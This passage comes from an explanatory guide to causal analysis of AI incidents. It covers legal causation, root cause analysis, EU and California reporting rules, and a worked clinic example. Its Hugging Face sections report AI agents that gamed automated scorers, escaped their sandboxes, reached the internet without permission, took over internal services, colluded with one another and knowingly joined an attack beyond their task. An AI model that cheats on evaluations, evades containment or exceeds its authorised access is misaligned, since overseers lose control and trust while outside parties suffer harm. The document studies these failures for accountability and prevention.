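Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million. In September the plaintiffs argued that the jury had enough evidence that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The case was still before the court in November,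 when Tesla argued that the driver's recklessness, not any defect, had caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The 67 and 33 per cent shares are hard to read as measures of causation, because neither side's account of the crash produces a two-to-one split. If the plaintiffs are right that the crash needed both an inattentive driver and a defective car, each factor passes the but-for test and the Shapley value gives each 50 per cent. If Tesla is right that no defect played a part, the driver's share is 100 per cent and the car's is 0.

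The jury more likely compared how badly the driver and the company had behaved. It could have thought that a driver who takes his eyes off the road at that speed is twice as much at fault as a company that exaggerates what its system can do. That is a moral judgement, and people who agreed on every detail of the crash could still disagree about it. *Causal Comparisons*, by the legal scholar Strassfeld, examines whether courts could divide responsibility by comparing causes instead, and finds that "A was a more important cause than B" has several meanings. A court would have to choose one of them before a jury could compare the causes.

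The percentages determined how much of the compensation Tesla had to pay, but not the punitive damages, which the jury imposed on Tesla alone. As a result, Tesla faces much the larger bill, although its share of the responsibility was 33 per cent.

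## Deciding where to stop going back

The causes an investigator finds have earlier causes. The clinic's managers brought the launch forward for some reason, perhaps because a grant was about to expire, and whoever set the terms of the grant had reasons too. No investigator has time to trace all of these, so every investigation stops somewhere. People often call the last cause it reached the "root cause", though some critics object to the term.

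### Three places where investigators stop

In *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents*, published in 1990, Rasmussen described where the search ends in practice. Investigators seldom state a rule. They stop when they lack the information to go further, when they reach something abnormal but familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find something they know how to cure. In the clinic example, these habits could produce five different root causes:

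| Investigator | Why the search stops | "Root cause" |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant working for the clinic | The developer won't release its training records | The model's habit of agreeing |
| Engineer who sets up chatbots | Missing instructions are a familiar fault | P (missing instruction) |
| Head nurse | She can put a nurse on the weekend roster | N (no nurse review) |
| Developer's researcher | He can change the reward | T (approval reward) |
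| Clinic's director | She can change how the clinic schedules launches | O (early launch) |

Rasmussen concluded that the stopping point depends on the purpose of the analysis and the investigator's role, so an operator, a designer and a judge may well give different causes for one accident. These five people considered different causes, rather than ranking the same causes differently. The engineer never asked why the instruction was missing, so he never reached the early launch, and he had no reason to look at the nurses' roster, which is on another branch.

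Stopping at a familiar fault is the riskiest of the three habits, because what seems familiar depends on earlier incidents rather than on this one. Stopping at a cause with a known fix makes sense if the aim is prevention, but the fixes investigators know tend to be ones their own employer can carry out.

Going back one more step is worthwhile if the cause found there also affects other cases. Suppose the clinic's funder required 50 clinics to launch by the same date, and ten of them, including this one, dropped both safeguards to meet it. If those ten would otherwise have kept their safeguards, the deadline caused 10 × 296, or 2,960, extra harms for every 1,000 urgent conversations at each clinic. An investigator who stopped at O would have found only a tenth of those harms. If the deadline applied to this clinic alone and will never recur, tracing the launch back to it requires proving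 another causal link and adds hardly any protection.

### How the law stops

A court deciding whether somebody must pay for a harm usually starts with the but-for test. It then asks whether the defendant's conduct was a proximate cause, a question English lawyers call remoteness. The court only has to decide whether responsibility extends back to this defendant, so it doesn't need to find the earliest cause.

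#### Foreseeability and the scope of the risk

In 1951, the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney harbour. Sparks from welding at a nearby wharf ignited the oil, and the fire damaged the wharf. The fire would not have happened without the crew's carelessness. Yet in 1961 the Privy Council in London, which heard appeals from Australia, held that the ship's charterers were not liable for it. The trial judge had found that nobody could reasonably have foreseen that this oil would burn on water.

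The owners of two other ships damaged in the fire brought a second case. Their evidence showed that the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and the charterers lost in 1966. Foreseeability therefore depends on both what happened and the court's evidence about what people could have known.

American courts often ask instead whether the harm came from the risk that made the conduct careless. Somebody who hands a loaded gun to a child is liable if it goes off, but not if the child drops it and breaks her toe. In the clinic, nurse review is meant to prevent delayed treatment, so the patient's injury is within the scope of the risk. If she had stayed at home because of the assistant's reply and a burglar had attacked her there, the reply would pass the but-for test, but the attack would be outside that scope because the risk of burglary isn't what makes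 false reassurance careless.

#### The free act of another person

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that another person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal chain if that person meant to bring about the harm or exploit the situation. The House of Lords applied a similar principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who injected himself and died. The Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction because the man was an adult who had freely chosen to inject what he knew was heroin.

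The clinic couldn't use this argument about the Saturday patient's decision to wait. She made the decision herself, but it was not an informed decision, because the assistant had just told her that waiting was safe.

A deliberate act also doesn't break the chain if the defendant's job was to prevent it. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), boys from a youth detention centre escaped from the officers in charge of them and deliberately damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the officers could still owe the yacht's owner a duty of care, because such damage was very likely if the boys escaped.

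### Whether an AI system's action can break the chain

The argument for treating an AI system's action as a break in the chain of causation rests on unpredictability. A developer that couldn't have foreseen what its system would do seems no more to blame than the charterers in the first *Wagon Mound* case. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer warned that courts might treat what a system learned after leaving its designers as a superseding cause, the American term for a later event that ends an earlier party's liability. He worried that victims might then have nobody to claim from.

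One argument against letting an AI system's own actions relieve its developer of responsibility is that the system can't pay damages or stand trial. Hart and Honoré's principle moves responsibility from one person to another who can bear it. Someone who thinks a sufficiently capable system acts freely could reject this argument. *Dorset Yacht* supplies a better one, because it works even if the system acts freely. If a company had a duty to contain a system, the system's escape can't excuse the company's failure to contain it. Where nobody could have foreseen the behaviour, the ordinary foreseeability rule already protects the developer, so courts have little need for a special rule about AI.

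In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own false statement about fares. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial on what had caused his death. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash, so it evidently didn't think the driver's recklessness had broken the chain of causation, though the intervening act in that case was a human's.

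California has dealt with part of the question by statute. Under AB 316, in effect since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills entered the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, along with a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give causes at all four levels:

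| Level | Cause | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Agents tried to cheat, rarely gave up and took on one another's goals | Records of their actions and written reasoning |
| Training | Some agents earned rewards by cheating | Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model |
| Deployment | The test included tasks with no known solution | No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198 |
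| Deployment | The test ran with reduced safeguards | In later tests, ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely |
| Organisation | Early signs did not reach the people in charge | A team saw forbidden internet access in late May, and on-call staff let a test continue on 27 June |

On average, a task that no model had solved came up about 47 times as often as one that had been solved. This is a strong association, but it doesn't prove that the unsolved tasks were impossible, although the test's creators estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets could not be exploited in the intended way.

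The evidence about training is weaker. OpenAI found that cheating had increased and that training had rewarded it, and concluded that this "may have contributed". It did not report training a similar model without those rewards.

OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but it did not cover this test. OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That version was improved with the benefit of hindsight, so the one available in July might have done worse. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and on 27 June staff let the test continue after receiving one.

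#### Stopping at a cure

OpenAI's staff seem to have stopped tracing causes too early even before the breach. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, they discovered that agents had taken control of it. They closed the security holes they had found, which is a familiar kind of repair, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents' tendency to look for such holes was a less familiar problem, and it remained. By 8 July, agents again had internet access that they weren't meant to have.

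OpenAI later traced the intrusion to a more remote cause. In its September update, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company wrote that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. It now attributed the intrusion to models that resorted to misaligned strategies, ones their developer did not want, when tasks were hard.

#### What the outside investigators examined

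OpenAI invited two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the models' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later, which may be why *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

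Within that week, the work of Wijk and colleagues made the account of the near cause more exact. OpenAI described agents looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

Their scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. At OpenAI's request, they did consider whether the test's design had contributed, and concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

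The starting date affects which cause looks like the root. An investigator who starts on 7 July finds agents facing impossible test tasks and will naturally blame the test. OpenAI's account begins on 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on web pages the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to get round the restriction and failed, but by 26 May others had succeeded. The model mainly responsible for the July breach trained while such workarounds were available. If the account starts in May, the test looks more like a trigger, and the training looks like the structuring cause that made models respond to impossible tasks in this way.

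#### OpenAI's position and its critics'

The narrow scope had advantages. OpenAI gave the outsiders access while it was still investigating, and shared about 1,300 records of agents' runs, including their written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment from OpenAI, called this an excellent precedent. OpenAI's own report covered the earlier months, and the company said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

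METR had itself argued in July for investigations that go further back. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. It accepted that this could take months and that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner.

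Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, gave OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders and accepted that there could be legitimate reasons for the limits on the investigation. They objected that the company "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The three investigators had six days and relied heavily on one of the models involved in the incident to analyse the data. They couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't replay its decisions under changed conditions. Platformer pointed out that the outside investigation did not cover 13 to 19 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems.

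Other critics looked to earlier decisions. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, relaying an article in *Fortune*, reports an argument by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors that trying to cheat in the July test carried no extra penalty, because an agent that admitted it couldn't solve a task got the same failing score as one caught cheating. If success scores 1, an honest failure scores 0 and cheating works one time in five, a penalty of more than 0.25 for being caught would make honesty the better choice. But a scoring rule can encourage cheating only in a model that has already learned to pursue scores, so this explanation also depends on training.

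#### The California lawsuit

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The reply has some force as a complaint about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta also had incidents during testing, but it doesn't rule out OpenAI's decisions as a cause of the attack.

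A company's culture is the most remote cause anyone has proposed here, and the hardest to establish. The state needs evidence of it from outside this incident. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the complaint makes two relevant allegations. The first is that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The second is that OpenAI detected an escape on 20 September within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours. No court has tested these claims. If true, the second would be better evidence than the first, because the number of incidents also depends on how many tests a company runs and how carefully it checks them.

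Bonta's office also called the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI attributed it to a rare and unexpected combination of events. Each description could be fair for a different decision. In early May, OpenAI had less reason to expect agents to break out and work together. By 7 July, when testing resumed, its staff had seen agents reach the internet and take over an internal service. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could" have led to an earlier response, and in its summary that they "should" have, which is closer to admitting fault.

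Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. A defendant might argue that this was a deliberate and informed act that broke the chain of causation. But OpenAI had isolated the models partly to prevent unauthorised access to outside networks, so under the reasoning in *Dorset Yacht*, the models' decision to break out would not clear the company.

### Stating the stopping point

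No stopping point is right for every purpose, but investigators can state what the investigation was for, where it stopped and why. The consultant working for the clinic could write:

The investigation was meant to prevent similar harm. Investigators traced the clinic's role only as far as the decision to launch early, because the clinic can change how it schedules launches. They traced the model's role only as far as its tendency to agree with users, because the developer did not release the model's training records.

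The first branch stops where going further back no longer seemed useful, a judgement that someone with another purpose may reject. The second stops for lack of evidence, so the finding doesn't rule out the approval reward as a cause, and anyone who later obtains the records should continue from there.

If an investigation stops because its terms of reference end, the investigators should also name who set those terms. Wijk and colleagues did this, and listed the questions they had agreed to leave out. Readers can therefore rely on their account of what the agents did in that week of July without mistaking it for an explanation of why OpenAI's models had learned to cheat.

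## Writing a finding and checking someone else's

Investigators who agree on every cause of an incident can still leave readers with very different impressions, depending largely on the form they choose for their findings.

### Three forms of finding

| Form | How it might read for the clinic | What a reader can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| One probable cause with contributing factors | The probable cause was the assistant's failure to refer a patient with urgent symptoms. Contributing factors were the missing instruction, the lack of nurse review and the early launch. | Why one factor has a higher status than the others |
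| Unranked list | Contributing factors were the early launch, the missing instruction and the lack of nurse review. | That the early launch led to the other two factors, or how much each repair would help |
| Account of failed controls | The clinic relied on the model to recognise urgent symptoms. The developer relied on its customers to write suitable instructions. Neither checked. | Whether any of these failures made a difference to this patient |

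The NTSB names one probable cause, as it did for the Tempe crash, while the ATSB gives an unranked list. A single cause is easier to remember, and readers of a list may assume that every item mattered equally.

An account of failed controls, such as a CAST analysis, best explains why sensible people let the harm happen. But it can include failures that didn't affect the case. For example, the developer may have failed to warn its customers about urgent symptoms, but managers hurrying to launch might have ignored the warning anyway. The finding should therefore include the answer to the but-for question for each failure.

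### The case against "root cause"

Hospitals around the world use root cause analysis to investigate serious incidents. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) objects first to the name, because it implies that an investigator can find one cause or very few. The paper adds that techniques such as the "five whys", in which the investigator asks why something happened and then questions each answer the same way, favour a simple story over a wider view of the system.

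In the clinic case, for example, the patient came to harm because the assistant told her to wait. It told her to wait because an instruction was missing, and the instruction was missing because the managers launched early. Allowing only one answer to each "why" leaves out the approval reward and the absent nurse.

In the strictest sense, a root cause starts the sequence of events, and removing it prevents a recurrence. Underwood and Waterson associate this sense with the older, sequential methods. Nothing in the clinic example meets that standard. Even keeping the original launch date would leave 4 harms per 1,000 urgent conversations.

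Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. The investigation found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with a protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later another patient there received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had picked it. None of the measures, as described, stopped staff from bringing a second lens into the room, although the investigators had identified that as a cause.

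The weak point in this case was the remedy rather than the analysis. The same is true of several of the eight problems Peerally and colleagues list. They report estimates that hospitals carry out only 45 to 70 per cent of the actions that investigations recommend, and they say local teams often lack the expertise to investigate well. Renaming the method would solve neither problem.

Their objection about "many hands" is more directly about causes. A hospital has no control over the companies that supply its drugs and equipment, so its investigators may assign to the hospital what a supplier should fix. The clinic is in the same position with the developer. Peerally and colleagues recommend analysing many incidents together, which would help here. The approval reward does too little harm at one careful clinic for anyone to notice, but the harm might show up in pooled reports from 200 clinics.

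The term "root cause" is useful in that it encourages people to look beyond the nearest mistake, and Peerally and colleagues themselves call root cause analysis promising. The term also fits a bug that an engineer can reproduce and remove. For most AI incidents, it seems better to write "contributing factors" in the finding, even if people still call the process root cause analysis.

### What reporting rules require

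Companies write some findings because the law obliges them to. The rules differ a good deal in how much they require about causes.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline for the first report | What the report must cover about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, triggers the report; an investigation follows |
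| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The chain of events and a root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | A short, plain description of the incident |

#### The AI Act

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

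The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) applies a but-for test, under which an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it, or would probably not have occurred. This standard of "more probable" than not is easier to meet than the ATSB's 66 per cent. The words "in its concrete form" may also matter in cases of pre-emption. For example, if a telephone line would have sent the patient away anyway, a provider could dispute whether she would have suffered the same harm.

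In one of the draft's examples of indirect causation, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. But the draft excludes incidents due to "unexpected errors by the system-users". A provider that wanted to avoid reporting could try to describe an ordinary misunderstanding as such an error.

The test concerns the AI system as a whole, so a provider doesn't need to know whether the fault lay in training or in the instructions to establish that it has to report the incident.

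That comes later, in the provider's own investigation. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, the provider must not investigate by altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. The draft guidance mentions software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs. Adding a missing line to a system prompt would be a configuration change, so anyone making that repair should first save the old version.

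The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but it was still consulting on the draft that November. Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act, including Article 73, generally applies from 2 August 2026, but the sections that classify high-risk systems and set their main duties are postponed. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the classification rules apply, it is hard to see which systems Article 73 could cover.

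The July 2026 amendments, published by EUR-Lex, also changed who receives some reports. If one company develops both the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, it will usually report to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only infringements of fundamental rights, so if the clinic's assistant counted as one, its maker would have to report the patient's injury under the separate medical device rules.

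#### The Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. The deadlines listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* include an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

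Ezell and colleagues noted that the third draft of the Code called for a "root cause analysis" but that the EU had not explained how to do one. The final Code of July 2025 keeps the phrase and adds that signatories are to describe the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. This covers behaviour and deployment fairly well. Training choices and organisational decisions could also count as contributing factors, but the Code doesn't name them, so a company could easily leave them out.

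The Code states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier for companies to report doubtful cases. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, discusses a report that OpenAI sent to the Commission after its agents took over a German wiki. Hennis doubts that the event met the legal definition, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. The absence of a report also proves little. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

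#### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury. As enacted, it requires a report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A developer can comply without explaining the cause. That makes sense for an early warning, but such a report is not a finding about what caused the incident.

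### The presumption of a causal link

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Normally, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Under Article 10, a court must presume either or both if the claimant shows that they are at least likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

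This rule might help the Saturday patient a great deal, because she could not retrain the model. If a court accepted that the approval reward had made the model defective, she could cite the 0.60 probability that her harm depended on that reward. The developer, which is best able to run the experiment, would then have to produce evidence to the contrary.

A presumption decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the patient won because of a presumption, the judgment would not be evidence that the approval reward had in fact caused her harm, and an engineer should not rely on it as evidence when deciding whether to retrain the model.

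### How far analysts agree

If two competent analysts would reach different findings about the same incident, readers have less reason to trust either finding. Studies of HFACS have produced conflicting results, partly because they tested different things.

Li and Harris (2006) had two analysts code 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force. They agreed in about 72 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the category. Such percentages can mislead when a category is rare. Suppose two analysts read 100 reports and each finds unsafe supervision in ten, but only two of those reports are the same. They agree on those two and on the 82 in which neither found it, so they agree 84 per cent of the time, though they mostly disagree about where the problem occurred. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

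κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance alone would give an agreement of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.82, so κ is (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Li and Harris's κ values ranged from 0.44 to 0.83, which is moderate to very good.

Ergai and colleagues (2016) gave 125 safety professionals two days of training and asked them to sort 95 causal factors into the HFACS categories. The researchers, who included the two creators of HFACS, judged the results reliable. But the participants were already given the factors, so the study tested whether people label causes the same way and did not test whether they find the same causes.

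Olsen and Shorrock (2010) ran three studies at an Australian military air traffic control unit, using a local version of HFACS to analyze incident reports. Agreement between analysts was low, even for the broad categories, and the same people were inconsistent when they repeated their own analyses months later. These studies are closer to what an investigator does, although the local version may have been worse than the original.

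Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson (2019) compared four published analyses of the 2014 *Sewol* ferry disaster, two made with AcciMap and two with STAMP. They found many differences in the contributing factors and in the links between them. Four analyses by separate teams are too few to show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the analysts.

The instructions that investigators follow also matter. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight investigation manuals and found that all of them assumed a similar model of accidents, in which causes combine along a roughly linear path. They concluded that "what you look for is what you find", and that organisations then fix what investigators find. They studied only the manuals and didn't compare teams using different manuals to investigate the same accident, so the size of the effect is unknown. The principle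 is still plausible. For example, a company whose incident form has boxes for "model", "prompt" and "user" will probably attribute few incidents to the decision to launch.

### Recurrent faults and their signs

*Hindsight.* In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, people who knew how a historical conflict had ended rated that outcome as more likely than people who didn't know did. A report shows hindsight when it lists the warnings that came true without counting those that didn't. If the clinic's managers received 40 written concerns before the launch and one was about urgent symptoms, quoting only that one makes the harm look easy to foresee, so the investigator should describe all 40.

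*Blame on the nearest person.* The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The operator shields the technology and its maker from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from impact. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left crews with little practice flying by hand at high altitude.

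The sign is a finding that names the person who was supposed to watch the system but not how much time, information and authority they had. Suppose the clinic has one nurse check 600 conversations in a ten-hour weekend shift. She has a minute for each, and the next missed appendicitis will look like her mistake. The term can also excuse too much. The operator in Tempe had been watching television and could have chosen not to.

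*Vague blame of culture.* If a report's only recommendation is to strengthen the culture, the investigators probably found no specific decision that the culture affected and no evidence of that culture from outside the incident.

*A developer investigating itself.* Peerally and colleagues warn that investigators who depend on the organisation they are investigating may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience". A sign of this in an AI company's report is that every cause is either outside the company or something it has already fixed. But the company usually has the best records, and it can investigate itself honestly, as Anthropic did when it revised its first account of its models' break-ins. Outside investigators may not be fully independent either. For example, OpenAI set the period that outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident examined.

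Insurers could provide another check. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. An insurer is biased toward finding a cause that its policy excludes, because that saves it money, but this bias at least differs from the developer's.

### A model finding

The finding below is for the clinic example and assumes that the developer agreed to retrain the model once and that the clinic had kept its old roster and draft instructions.

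> The clinic's assistant told a patient with appendicitis that she could wait instead of referring her to a nurse, and the delay harmed her. Investigators estimated the chance that she would have escaped harm without each factor. These chances overlap and are not shares of blame. The early launch left the clinic with no weekend nurse review and no instruction on urgent symptoms. Without the early launch, her chance of escaping harm was 99 per cent (moderate confidence, from the old roster and draft instructions). With weekend nurse review, it was 90 per cent (moderate confidence, from test conversations on weekdays), and with the missing instruction, it was 87 per cent (high confidence, from 400 replays). Without training on user approval, it was 60 per cent (low confidence, from replays of one retrained model), which is below the 66 per cent standard for a contributing factor. Investigators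 did not ask why the managers hurried or why the developer chose to reward user approval. The clinic commissioned the investigation and set its scope.

The confidence is how sure the investigators are of the percentage. The 99 per cent is right if the roster and drafts reflect what the clinic would have done, and the investigators are only moderately sure that they do. The 60 per cent could easily be off by 30 points in either direction, because it comes from a single retrained model.

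### Questions for judging a finding

- What should have happened instead, according to the finding?
- For each factor, did somebody remove it and see what changed? If not, what is the evidence?
- Does the list include one cause under two names, or a cause alongside its own effects without saying so?
- Where did the investigators stop, and was it for lack of evidence, lack of time or because somebody told them to?
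- Who chose the investigators, the period and the records, and what did that party stand to lose?
- Would the warnings in the report have stood out to somebody who didn't know what was coming?
- If the finding blames a person, could a careful replacement have done better with the same time and information?
- Which of the causes will still be there after the promised repairs?
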